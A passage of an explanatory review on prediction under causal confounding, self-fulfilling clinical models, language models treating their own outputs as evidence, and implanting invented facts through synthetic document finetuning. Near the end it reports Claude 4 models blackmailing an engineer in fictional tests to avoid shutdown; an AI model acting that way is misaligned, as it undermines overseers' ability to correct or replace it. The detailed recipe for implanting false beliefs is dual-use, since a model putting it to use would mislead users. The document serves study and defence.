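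The problem is harder when nobody recorded the confounders for one of the groups. Child welfare agencies often know less about children who stay at home than about those they remove. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Selective Confounding* (Kiani, Barton and colleagues, 2023) uses children who returned home within 30 days of removal, because agencies have full records on them and can also see what happens to them at home. The method assumes that a quick return means the removal was a mistake, not that the home had changed.

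### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Once doctors act on a prediction, it affects the outcomes that later models learn from. Researchers call this performative prediction. Suppose a hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk of death is above 15 percent and retrains its model on the latest records. The first model predicts a 14 percent risk for frail patients, so they go untreated and half of them die. The second model predicts a 50 percent risk, so doctors treat them all and 10 percent die. The third predicts a 10 percent risk, and treatment stops again. Each model fits its training data but is wrong as soon as the hospital uses it.

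*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) explains that a model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produces leaves it unchanged. But stability doesn't make a model good for patients. Suppose 50 percent of frail patients die without treatment and 10 percent die with it, and doctors treat a share of them equal to twice the predicted risk. If the model predicts a risk of 27.8 percent, doctors treat 55.6 percent of these patients, and 27.8 percent die. The prediction is accurate and retraining would settle on it, yet only 10 percent would die if doctors treated everyone. Zezulka and Genin make the same objection to predictions designed to come true. A model of untreated risk would keep predicting 50 percent, however many patients doctors treated.

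Deaths would reveal the problem in the first hospital, but not in one that van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. That hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and decides to spare those with the worst prospects the side effects. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy, but fast-growing tumours respond better to it than slow-growing ones.

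As an illustration, suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common. With radiotherapy, 60 percent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 percent of those with fast-growing ones survive for six months. If the patients with fast-growing tumours don't receive it, their survival rate drops to 20 percent. These extra deaths would raise the area under the curve, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients, from 0.60 to 0.71, and the hospital's monitoring would show this as an improvement.

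Checking calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match actual rates, doesn't solve the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. They prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after its introduction only if each group gets the same treatment as before, or the treatment has no effect on the groups whose treatment changed.

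Declining accuracy can be a good sign. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of American school districts that predict which students may not graduate and then give them extra help. If the help works, some of the predictions will turn out wrong.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Repeating such a trial for every update is usually impractical. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use earlier trials to calculate a range for a new model's effect. They assume, among other things, that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. Trial data can refute this assumption but can't prove it. The researchers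 have tested the method only in a simulation.

### When a whole group was always treated

Suppose doctors had treated every frail patient. The records would show that 10 percent of them died, and would contain no untreated frail patients. A model trained on untreated patients would have data only on those who weren't frail, and might predict a 20 percent death rate for frail patients too. It would be predicting the right quantity, the risk of death without treatment, but its estimate for frail patients would again depend on outcomes that nobody saw.

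*How do causal assumptions work?* (2026) distinguishes gaps that arise by chance from those that arise because some people could not have received the other treatment. More records may fill a chance gap, but not one that a fixed rule creates. Coston and colleagues (2020) suggest leaving out cases where the decision is nearly certain, because staff don't need a tool for them. That is safe only if nobody later uses the tool on such cases, but a hospital might use it on its asthma patients.

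Acting on a model can also create such a gap. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers a model that excludes patients with less than a 10 percent chance of survival from a scarce life-support treatment that oxygenates the blood outside the body. If the treatment improves, nobody will notice that it could now save some of these patients, because they never receive it.

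Experts can estimate the missing outcomes, but nobody can check their estimates. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. Nobody could know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had limited it or another condition, such as organ failure, had intervened. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery.

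A model trained only on patients with known outcomes differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points on the uncertain patients, and generally gave them better chances. A second model, trained to agree with the experts and to put much more weight on known bad outcomes, differed by only 5 points. The two models ranked the patients with known outcomes almost equally well (0.882 and 0.884), but the second model's probabilities for those patients were far less accurate. Its mean squared error was 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first model and 0.25 for predicting 50 percent for everyone. Agreement with the experts also doesn't show that the second model was right about the uncertain patients, since the experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who stopped treatment.

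A range may represent the uncertainty better than a single estimate. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) calculates one by assuming a limit on how fast the expected outcome can change outside the well-covered data. For example, suppose every frail patient received at least 20 milligrams of a drug, and 10 percent died at that dose. If each milligram less can change the risk by at most one percentage point, the risk at zero is between 0 and 30 percent. But the true risk at zero in the example is 50 percent, so the assumed limit was too strict. Nobody could detect this from the records, because they include no frail patients who received lower doses.

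### Choosing which risk to predict

The case for predicting outcomes under specified decisions is strongest when people will use the predictions to choose between those decisions. Zezulka and Genin point out that "high risk" can mean "high risk unless you intervene" or "high risk whatever you do", which require opposite responses. In their example of an employment service, some officials want to give training places to the people in greatest need and others to those who would benefit most. Both groups can use estimates of each person's prospects with and without training. In Swiss data, training tended to help high-risk workers more, so the two aims were largely compatible, which a forecast under past decisions would not have shown.

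Ordinary forecasts also assume that future patients will get treatment in the same way as past ones, which nobody can test in advance. Van Geloven and colleagues note that the forecasts stay accurate only if this assumption holds, and that a model meant to guide treatment is likely to change how patients are treated.

But the counterfactual target doesn't always make much difference. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* (2026) adapted a prostate cancer model to predict the risk of the cancer spreading if no patient had surgery. The adapted model did only marginally better than the original, although according to the paper, the gains should be larger where treatment has a stronger link to the outcome. An ordinary forecast is enough where decisions don't affect the outcome, as when someone uses a weather forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella.

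Hidden confounders or missing overlap can make a counterfactual estimate badly wrong without any sign in the data. Randomised trials remove the confounding, but *From algorithms to action* (2024) notes that they are generally too small to model many patient characteristics. A hospital should therefore not use an extrapolated estimate of untreated risk to justify withdrawing a treatment that a group has always received.

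Treatment thresholds can supply some of the missing evidence. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) compares patients just above a threshold with similar patients just below it. If the threshold moves from 10 to 15 percent during the study, patients with a predicted risk of 12 percent get treatment before the change but not after it, so the records contain outcomes with and without treatment at that level of risk. The comparison works only if doctors and patients can't adjust the model's inputs to get the decision they want, and it provides little evidence about patients far from any threshold the hospital has used.

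## Predictive models that take their own actions as evidence

A hospital's doctors chose treatments using what they knew about each patient. A model trained on the hospital's records can learn to predict both the doctors' choices and their patients' outcomes. Suppose the hospital then lets the model choose treatments by picking whatever it predicts a doctor would pick. The model lacks some of the information the doctors had, but it still predicts outcomes as if a doctor had chosen the treatment.

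*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "auto-suggestive delusion" for the error a predictive model makes when it treats an action it generated itself as evidence about hidden facts. The error can affect any system that acts by predicting what someone else would do, including a language model, which writes by predicting the next piece of text. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because even a perfect predictor of other agents can make this mistake.

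### The prize and the frog

The simplest example in the paper has two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, and a the number of the box that someone opens. When the model observes the expert opening box 1, Bayes' rule gives

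P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

In each product, the first number is the probability that the expert opens box 1 under a given arrangement, and the second is the probability of that arrangement. The model therefore predicts the prize with certainty and is always right.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It predicts that an expert would open each box with probability ½, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it applies the same calculation to its own choice, it again assigns probability 1 to finding the frog, as it would have if it had picked box 2. In fact, it will find the frog only half the time.

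The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's choice didn't. The model should therefore treat its choice as an intervention, written do(a = 1). If it opens box 1 with probability q, then q is the same under both arrangements and cancels out:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

Like the patients' ages in the clinic, the location of the prize affects both the action and the outcome. The records alone aren't enough to determine which calculation is right. If opening a box somehow caused the prize to be in it, the records would look the same, and the model would be right to be certain. The error also occurs when the expert is imperfect. If the expert found the prize 90 percent of the time, the model would expect to find it just as often.

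### Failures that strengthen a wrong belief

A delusion can survive many failures when outcomes are less conclusive than opening a box and finding a frog. Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. The expert knows which arm is best, and pulls it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time.

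Suppose the model starts by giving each arm a 20 percent probability of being best, then pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an expert's, the pull is evidence for arm 3 over any other arm by 6 to 1, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other. The lack of a payout is evidence against arm 3 by 3 to 1. Together they double the odds that arm 3 is best, so its probability rises to 33 percent. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, only the lack of a payout counts, and the probability falls to about 8 percent.

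Each further failure on arm 3 would double the odds again. An arm that never paid out would soon look like the best one.

The researchers ran each version three times for 20 rounds. The version that treated its pulls as evidence mostly pulled a wrong arm in two of its three runs. In one of these, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won only five of the 20 rounds. The version that treated its pulls as interventions tried more arms at first, and by the end of every run it was mostly pulling the best one. Three runs are weak evidence, but the results match the calculation. The second version is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a long-established method that draws a guess about the hidden facts from the current probabilities and then acts as if the guess were true.

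### Training on what the expert would have done

The slot machine's designers could switch between the two calculations because they had written down every probability. A neural network trained on records only supplies predictions, and nobody can work out the effect of an intervention from these alone. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training. They tell the expert the hidden facts, but not the model, and repeat these steps:

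1. The model predicts the expert's next action, then draws its own action from that prediction.
2. The expert reveals what it would have done in the same situation, and the model receives a penalty of −log P(expert's action).
3. The model predicts what will follow its own action. The environment responds, and the model receives a penalty of −log P(actual outcome).
4. The model's action and the outcome go into the history for the next round. The expert's action does not.

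The penalty for outcomes is a factual error signal because it uses outcomes that happened, whereas the penalty for actions is counterfactual, since it depends on what the expert would have done in the model's place.

The method works because every action in the history comes from the model, which chose it without knowing the hidden facts. Such an action says nothing about those facts that earlier outcomes hadn't already shown, so the model learns not to treat it as evidence. Ortega and colleagues prove that the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal

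P(next action | do(past actions), past outcomes)

In the two-box game, the model finds the frog in half its attempts and learns to give the prize a probability of ½. If the game allowed a second try, the expert would open the other box after a frog, so the model would learn to do that too.

This method requires an expert who knows the hidden facts, is available throughout training, and can say what to do after mistakes that an expert would never make. Recordings of the expert can't replace the expert, because they don't show what would have followed if the model had chosen a different action. The engineers could switch to another recording that begins with the model's action, but the hidden facts may be different there. In the box game, every such recording would end with a prize, so the switch would confirm the model's delusion. Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone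 as an open problem.

The problem disappears if the model observes everything that guided the expert. If it can see where the prize is, its choice of box adds no information, and the two calculations give the same answer. The error is small when the model's observations nearly reveal the hidden facts, as when a robot's camera image makes clear which task it has to do.

Trained networks may only approximate the ideal result. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, studied a similar kind of training, in which a network sees a history of actions and rewards, possibly from random play, and learns to predict the best action. In theory, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this produces Thompson sampling. Two tests on slot-machine problems checked whether it did:

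- Changing the order of past pulls and rewards should make no difference to the next choice, because the machine itself doesn't change.
- Imagined future results should leave the network's action probabilities unchanged on average, because they contain no new information.

The networks failed the first test, and versions that could also predict rewards failed the second. They still performed about as well as Thompson sampling in some cases. The failures show that the proof for an ideal model doesn't carry over exactly to a real one, but not that the networks treated their own actions as evidence.

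### Correcting the model without an expert

A model can also learn from the real results of its own actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that in such data the model's actions are independent of the hidden facts, so retraining removes the delusion. In the two-box example, the new records would contain as many frogs as prizes. This method doesn't require an expert, but the hidden facts must be drawn anew for each attempt, and the model must see what really happened.

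One experiment used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The first ten positions in the code were the same in every game and the last five changed. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code, but it had no information about the last five positions in a new game. When it flipped those switches anyway, it predicted that the lock would open, because it always had for the experts. In a smaller version with three unknown positions, the model predicted success with near certainty after trying only four of the eight combinations.

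Retraining the model on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures, reduced the gap between its predicted chances and the true ones from 1.39 to 0.18 on the researchers' measure. Its success rate rose only slightly, from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. A model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05 percent of the time. Nearly all the skill therefore came from the experts' records, and retraining mainly corrected the model's predictions.

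### Expecting mistakes that the model would not make

A model can also mispredict its own future actions, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence. The model avoids a good plan because the agents in its training data usually ruined such plans with later mistakes, even though the model itself would carry the plan out correctly.

In their example, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times in a row. A player who chooses diamonds all three times always wins. A player who starts with hearts wins half the time, whatever the later choices. A player who starts with diamonds and later chooses hearts always loses.

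Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Half of them start with diamonds, and a quarter of those go on to choose two more, so 1/8 of all players win that way. The other half start with hearts, and half of those win, which is 1/4 of all players. Among the winners, the share that started with diamonds is

(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

To make the model play to win, the researchers condition it on winning, so it chooses each card as often as the winners did in the same position. It therefore starts with diamonds only one time in three. When it does, it always continues with diamonds, because every winner who started that way did so. The model would win every time if it started with diamonds, but it usually starts with hearts because random players tend to go wrong after diamonds.

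More records of random players wouldn't help, because 1/3 is the correct share of their wins that start with diamonds. But the model can learn from its own games. It starts with diamonds and wins in 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 of them, and starts with hearts and wins in 2/3 × ½ = 1/3, so half its wins now start with diamonds. If it retrains on these games and again plays as the winners did, it starts with diamonds half the time. Each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with diamonds, provided the model learns the winners' frequencies exactly.

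| Player | Starts with diamonds | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model trained on random players | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining eventually leads to an optimal policy in any game with finitely many states and actions, a fixed length and a reward for winning at the end. The proof requires that the original players sometimes take each action in each state. If none of them ever started with diamonds, the model would never start with diamonds either, however often it was retrained.

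The researchers then trained a Decision Transformer, a network that predicts actions from a sequence of past states and a desired result, on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on winning, had it play against a random opponent, and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. They scored a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and measured incoherence as the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the condition that it wins.

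| Stage | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

The scores rose, but incoherence fell and then rose again, ending slightly above its starting level when the model moved first. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts only that incoherence vanishes after many rounds. But it means the experiment can't show that lower incoherence caused the better play. Copying moves from won games could improve a player's score for other reasons.

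Douglas and colleagues also suggest that developers could deliberately leave both flaws in place to stop a model from carrying out dangerous plans. This safeguard would be weak if anyone could retrain the model on its own results, because that retraining removes the flaws.

### Asking for a lucky result

Conditioning on a desired result causes a different problem when the result depends on chance. Suppose a model learns from people who chose between a sure payment of 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. If an engineer asks the model for a return of 10, it always gambles, because everyone who received 10 had gambled. It then earns 1 on average, which is less than the sure payment of 5.

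The model's predictions are correct for the people in the records, but conditioning on a return of 10 selects those who were lucky. Asking the model for the same return doesn't make it lucky. Ortega and colleagues describe this as another form of delusion, because the model treats the engineer's choice of goal as evidence about facts that the choice can't affect.

Retraining on the model's own games doesn't solve this problem if the engineer keeps asking for 10. The gamble is the only way to get 10, so every new game that gets 10 includes the gamble. In the card game, by contrast, winning was the right goal, so repeated retraining increased the probability of an outcome the players wanted.

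Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that conditioning on returns can fail badly in environments with random outcomes, but that it works when whatever the model is conditioned on carries no information about how those random outcomes turn out. Their method, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups and labels each episode with its group's average return. In the example, every gamble would be labelled 1, including the lucky ones, and every sure payment would be labelled 5. The highest return an engineer could then ask for would be 5, and the model would take the sure payment.

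ESPER's actual returns matched the requested returns much more closely than ordinary return conditioning's did, both in the number puzzle 2048 and in Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random. Neither the grouping nor the averaging is necessary where actions always have the same results.

### Language models that stand by their guesses

Douglas and colleagues give the example of a language model that guesses that Maxwell wrote a research paper. The name is now part of the text from which the model predicts its next words. In the training data, people who named an author had usually checked, so a name was good evidence of who wrote the paper. Suppose those people were right 95 percent of the time, while the model's guess has a 30 percent chance of being right. If the model treats its guess like any other text, it will continue as if Maxwell were 95 percent likely to be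 the author.

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions, but a standard language model processes both as text. Ortega and colleagues expect this to matter little when the prompt is informative. If the prompt includes a paper's title page, for example, the model can read the author's name there. They expect it to matter more when the prompt is ambiguous and the model can't look anything up.

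*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing whether a model treats its own answer as new evidence. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer while either showing or hiding its first one. Some prompts also included advice that the researchers had made up and presented as coming from another model.

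The model changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. The comparison is clearest in cases with no advice, where the model's confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, its confidence was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it never changed its answer. The model had produced the visible answer from the same question, so seeing it added no new information, and this overconfidence is what one would expect from the delusion.

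Simple copying doesn't explain the result. In an easier task, the researchers replaced the model's correct first answer with a wrong one, and the model rejected the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time. But other results don't fit the delusion, because treating its own words as evidence can't make a model give too much weight to someone else's advice. When the first answer was hidden, advice against it lowered the model's confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while advice in favour had about the right effect.

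Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. An error could be as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. The test measures a "blind spot":

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time when an error is in the user's message and 28 percent when the same error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 65 percent, the relative drop in accuracy. The average for 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 percent. These models could often correct an error in the user's message but not the same error in their own replies.

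Tsui attributes this to training data in which assistants almost never correct themselves. In several common datasets, the median example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent without retraining. This explanation is hard to separate from the delusion. If assistants' replies in the training data are nearly always right, a statement's appearance in a reply is strong evidence that it is true, unless it is followed by "Wait", which is strong evidence that it is false.

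The 64.5 percent applies to planted errors, and the effect was much smaller for natural ones. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may have been unable to detect the rest. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends having a model review its work in a fresh session, where the work no longer appears as its own, but did not measure whether this removes the blind spot.

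*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons at length before acting. As the model moved through a small grid with a key and a locked door, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. When they inserted reasoning that the model had written for a different decision, its choice followed the inserted text, so the words in its reasoning influenced its actions.

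But the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, and its certainty rose almost as much in the stretches before it had named any move as it did overall. Reading back its stated choice can't have made it certain, although reading back earlier steps in the reasoning may have. In three examples where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked, so a false belief about the grid doesn't explain those moves.

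### Training on the model's own outputs

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own answers and receives rewards for them. If the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, the model can learn how often its guesses fail, as the padlock model did. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this is one reason such training turns predictive models into more capable agents, but they tested the idea only on small games and left full-scale language models to future work.

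The benefit depends on what the reward measures. If the people or programs scoring the answers can't tell whether Maxwell wrote the paper, a confident wrong answer may score as high as a correct one. Training on the model's own text without any check is worse. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's output to the dataset for its next round of training will only confirm the model's delusions.

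Reasoning models, which developers usually train with reinforcement learning, had a small or negative blind spot in Tsui's tests. A negative value means that a model corrected errors in its own reply more often than errors in the user's message. This fits the idea that learning from their own results helps models, but models that had never done so showed the same improvement. Two smaller models, trained to imitate 600,000 samples of a reasoning model's writing, had blind spots 84.1 percent smaller on average than the models they were based on. Tsui also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 such examples, most of them not about mathematics. Its blind spot shrank by 76 percent on the test problems, which were mostly mathematical.

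A model can therefore learn to treat its own statements as possibly wrong just by imitating text that contains mistakes and corrections. But to identify which of its guesses are wrong, it needs results from outside its own text, such as a failed calculation, a search result or a padlock that stays shut.

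## Language models trained on accounts of invented events

A language model usually can't test what it reads the way the padlock model tested its guesses. Researchers have trained language models on accounts of invented events to find out when the models start to treat the events as real, and when this changes their behavior.

### Writing an invented fact into a model

The main method is synthetic document finetuning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to teach models 24 false facts, usually one per model. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The method has four steps:

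1. The researchers write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. It then comes up with ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them.
3. The researchers train the target model to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
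4. They question the trained model and give it tasks in which the fact matters.

The description keeps the documents consistent with one another. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the description would have to specify whether a year on Earth was still the same length.

The web pages keep the model from mentioning the fact where it doesn't belong. A model trained only on invented documents about a drug's false history might mention the drug when asked for help with a novel. The researchers also began each invented document with a short marker, which made the model less likely to bring up the fact in other contexts. The documents for one fact totaled about 20 million tokens, or pieces of words, and cost about $80 to generate.

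### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two others. In prompting, the model's instructions present the fact as true. In mechanistic editing, researchers directly change the weights that link a subject to an answer. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and measured the depth of a belief in three ways:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the fact in tasks that depend on it only indirectly? One task was to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, since hotter ovens may wear out sooner.
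- **Robustness.** Does the belief survive a challenge? The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another test, a second model argued against the fact over four turns.
- **Internal representation.** Does the model's internal activity for the false statement look like its activity for true ones? A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on that activity, makes the comparison.

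Mechanistic editing did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false facts in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged. Models trained on documents mostly kept the false facts, and sometimes tried to persuade the model challenging them. More time to reason made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, rarely changed its position partway through its reasoning, even when the researchers told it to look for contradictions. The false facts were at least as robust in larger models as in smaller ones.

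How well the training worked depended on how plausible the fact was to begin with.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Robust, and even a stricter probe could not tell it from a true fact |
| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Robust, and the stricter probe missed three facts out of five |
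| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly robust, but the stricter probe detected it |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often fragile, and the stricter probe detected it |

The model trained on the gravity documents used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text.

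The standard probe was trained to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones. It classified most of the false facts as true, including those that the researchers had only put in a prompt. Prompted models often dropped these facts under questioning, so passing this probe is weak evidence of a lasting belief. The stricter probe tested for any signal that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. Finding one did not necessarily mean that the model disbelieved the fact, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

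### Consistency matters more than realism

To find out what makes the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set that contradicted the described world, mentioned the false fact only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names. They then had a language model improve one quality at a time. Making the documents consistent, or having them restate the fact clearly and directly, strengthened the belief substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less.

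The apparent authority of the source hardly mattered either, as the documents worked equally well whether they cited real institutions, invented ones or none. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, repeatedly rewording the original description was enough for direct questions, but a wide range of documents worked much better for indirect tasks, such as the bakery's budget.

The researchers labelled every document at the top as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The labels weakened the model's belief in the blatant errors but made little or no difference for more plausible claims, even though the model, when asked, could easily recognise from the labels that the documents were false. Labelling false accounts is therefore not a reliable way to stop a model from believing them.

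One instruction did prevent the model from adopting the false fact. Slocum and colleagues wrote conversations in which an assistant stated the fact, and began each with an instruction to pretend that it was true. After training on these conversations, the model did not treat the fact as true when the instruction was removed. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents.

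### Belief or role-play

A model that talks as if a false fact were true may believe it or may only be pretending. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the two are often hard to distinguish, and that a prompt can change what a model seems to believe. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. In less plausible scenarios, such as one in which it was a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, Gemini almost always returned to its own identity when told it could stop role-playing.

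A model that accepts something in one context may therefore not accept it in another. Smith and colleagues expect the same difficulty with models trained to behave in a certain way, because these models' beliefs and motives are no easier to determine.

*Believe It or Not* answers part of this objection with a direct comparison. A model instructed to pretend that a false fact was true answered simple questions accordingly, but did poorly at keeping up the pretence when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. Models trained on documents that presented the fact as true mostly kept affirming it under the same instruction, so they weren't playing a role that they would drop on request.

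The models could still be playing a role that training had made hard to drop. These tests can't rule that out, but for many purposes it wouldn't matter, because the model would still write software that set an oven to 450 °F. The tests can show where a false fact affects a model's answers and what it takes to dislodge it, but as the gravity example shows, they can't always give a single answer to whether the model believes it.

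### Learning a belief from reactions

The invented documents stated their facts openly. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can also pick up a belief that its training data only imply. They trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Another language model wrote the reactions from the point of view of someone who believed they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Each of the six beliefs had about 343 reactions, and hardly any named the belief.

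The study is based on Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that a single belief about oneself shapes a person's immediate reactions, what they notice and remember, how they explain events and how they cope. The researchers trained the models only on immediate reactions. They then tested the rest with a questionnaire written by clinicians, which offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief. They counted the reply to which a model gave the highest average probability as its choice. On the kinds of question not covered in training, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 16.7 percent of the time on average before training, which is the rate expected by chance, and between 31 and 41 percent of the time afterwards.

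During training, the researchers instructed the models to reply as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When the researchers removed these instructions or told the models to be a helpful assistant, 44 to 88 percent of the shift remained, so a rise of 20 percentage points would have shrunk to about 9 to 18 points.

Attributing the reactions to somebody else didn't remove the shift either. In one model, the average shift was 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of a man called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet.

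Some behaviour on unrelated tasks changed as well:

- Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable answered "I don't know" more often than those trained on the reactions of someone who felt capable. On questions that both could answer correctly, they did so 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. They hadn't lost the knowledge, because both did about equally well when "I don't know" wasn't an option.
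- The "incapable" models were also more likely to stop trying after being told that an answer was wrong.
- Models trained on the "worthless" reactions were less likely to state a need of their own than those trained on the "worthy" ones.

Other predictions failed. The "unlovable" reactions had no clear effect of their own on behaviour, and none of the beliefs changed how readily a model conformed. Models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions more often, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Confidence and persistence on hard problems depended on whether the belief was positive or negative, not on which belief it was. The training did not make models more willing to help with harmful requests.

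The questionnaire results need some caution because a model might have come to prefer a certain kind of sentence, whatever the situation. When Wu and colleagues corrected for this in one model, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. The "I don't know" answers are better evidence that the training changed more than the models' choice of words, because the training data contained no factual questions. Wu and colleagues did not test how the models would respond to evidence against their new beliefs, so these beliefs may be less robust than those in *Believe It or Not*.

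### Stories about AIs that behave well

Invented events can also improve a model's conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) began with a problem in Claude 4, an older generation of Anthropic's models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, with few examples of an AI acting on its own. The researchers think that because of this, the models treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in the texts from their original training, including science fiction. In one test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

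The researchers therefore added different stories, written by a language model, about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of the character and values Claude should have. The stories were clearly fictional and not specifically about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, including what the AI was thinking and why it acted as it did. Training on such stories and a large set of documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In other experiments, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In further tests, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

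A false fact about cakes affects a model's work only if the model treats it as true. These stories could change the model's behavior, as the researchers intended, without the model treating their events as real. They gave it more examples of how an AI might behave.

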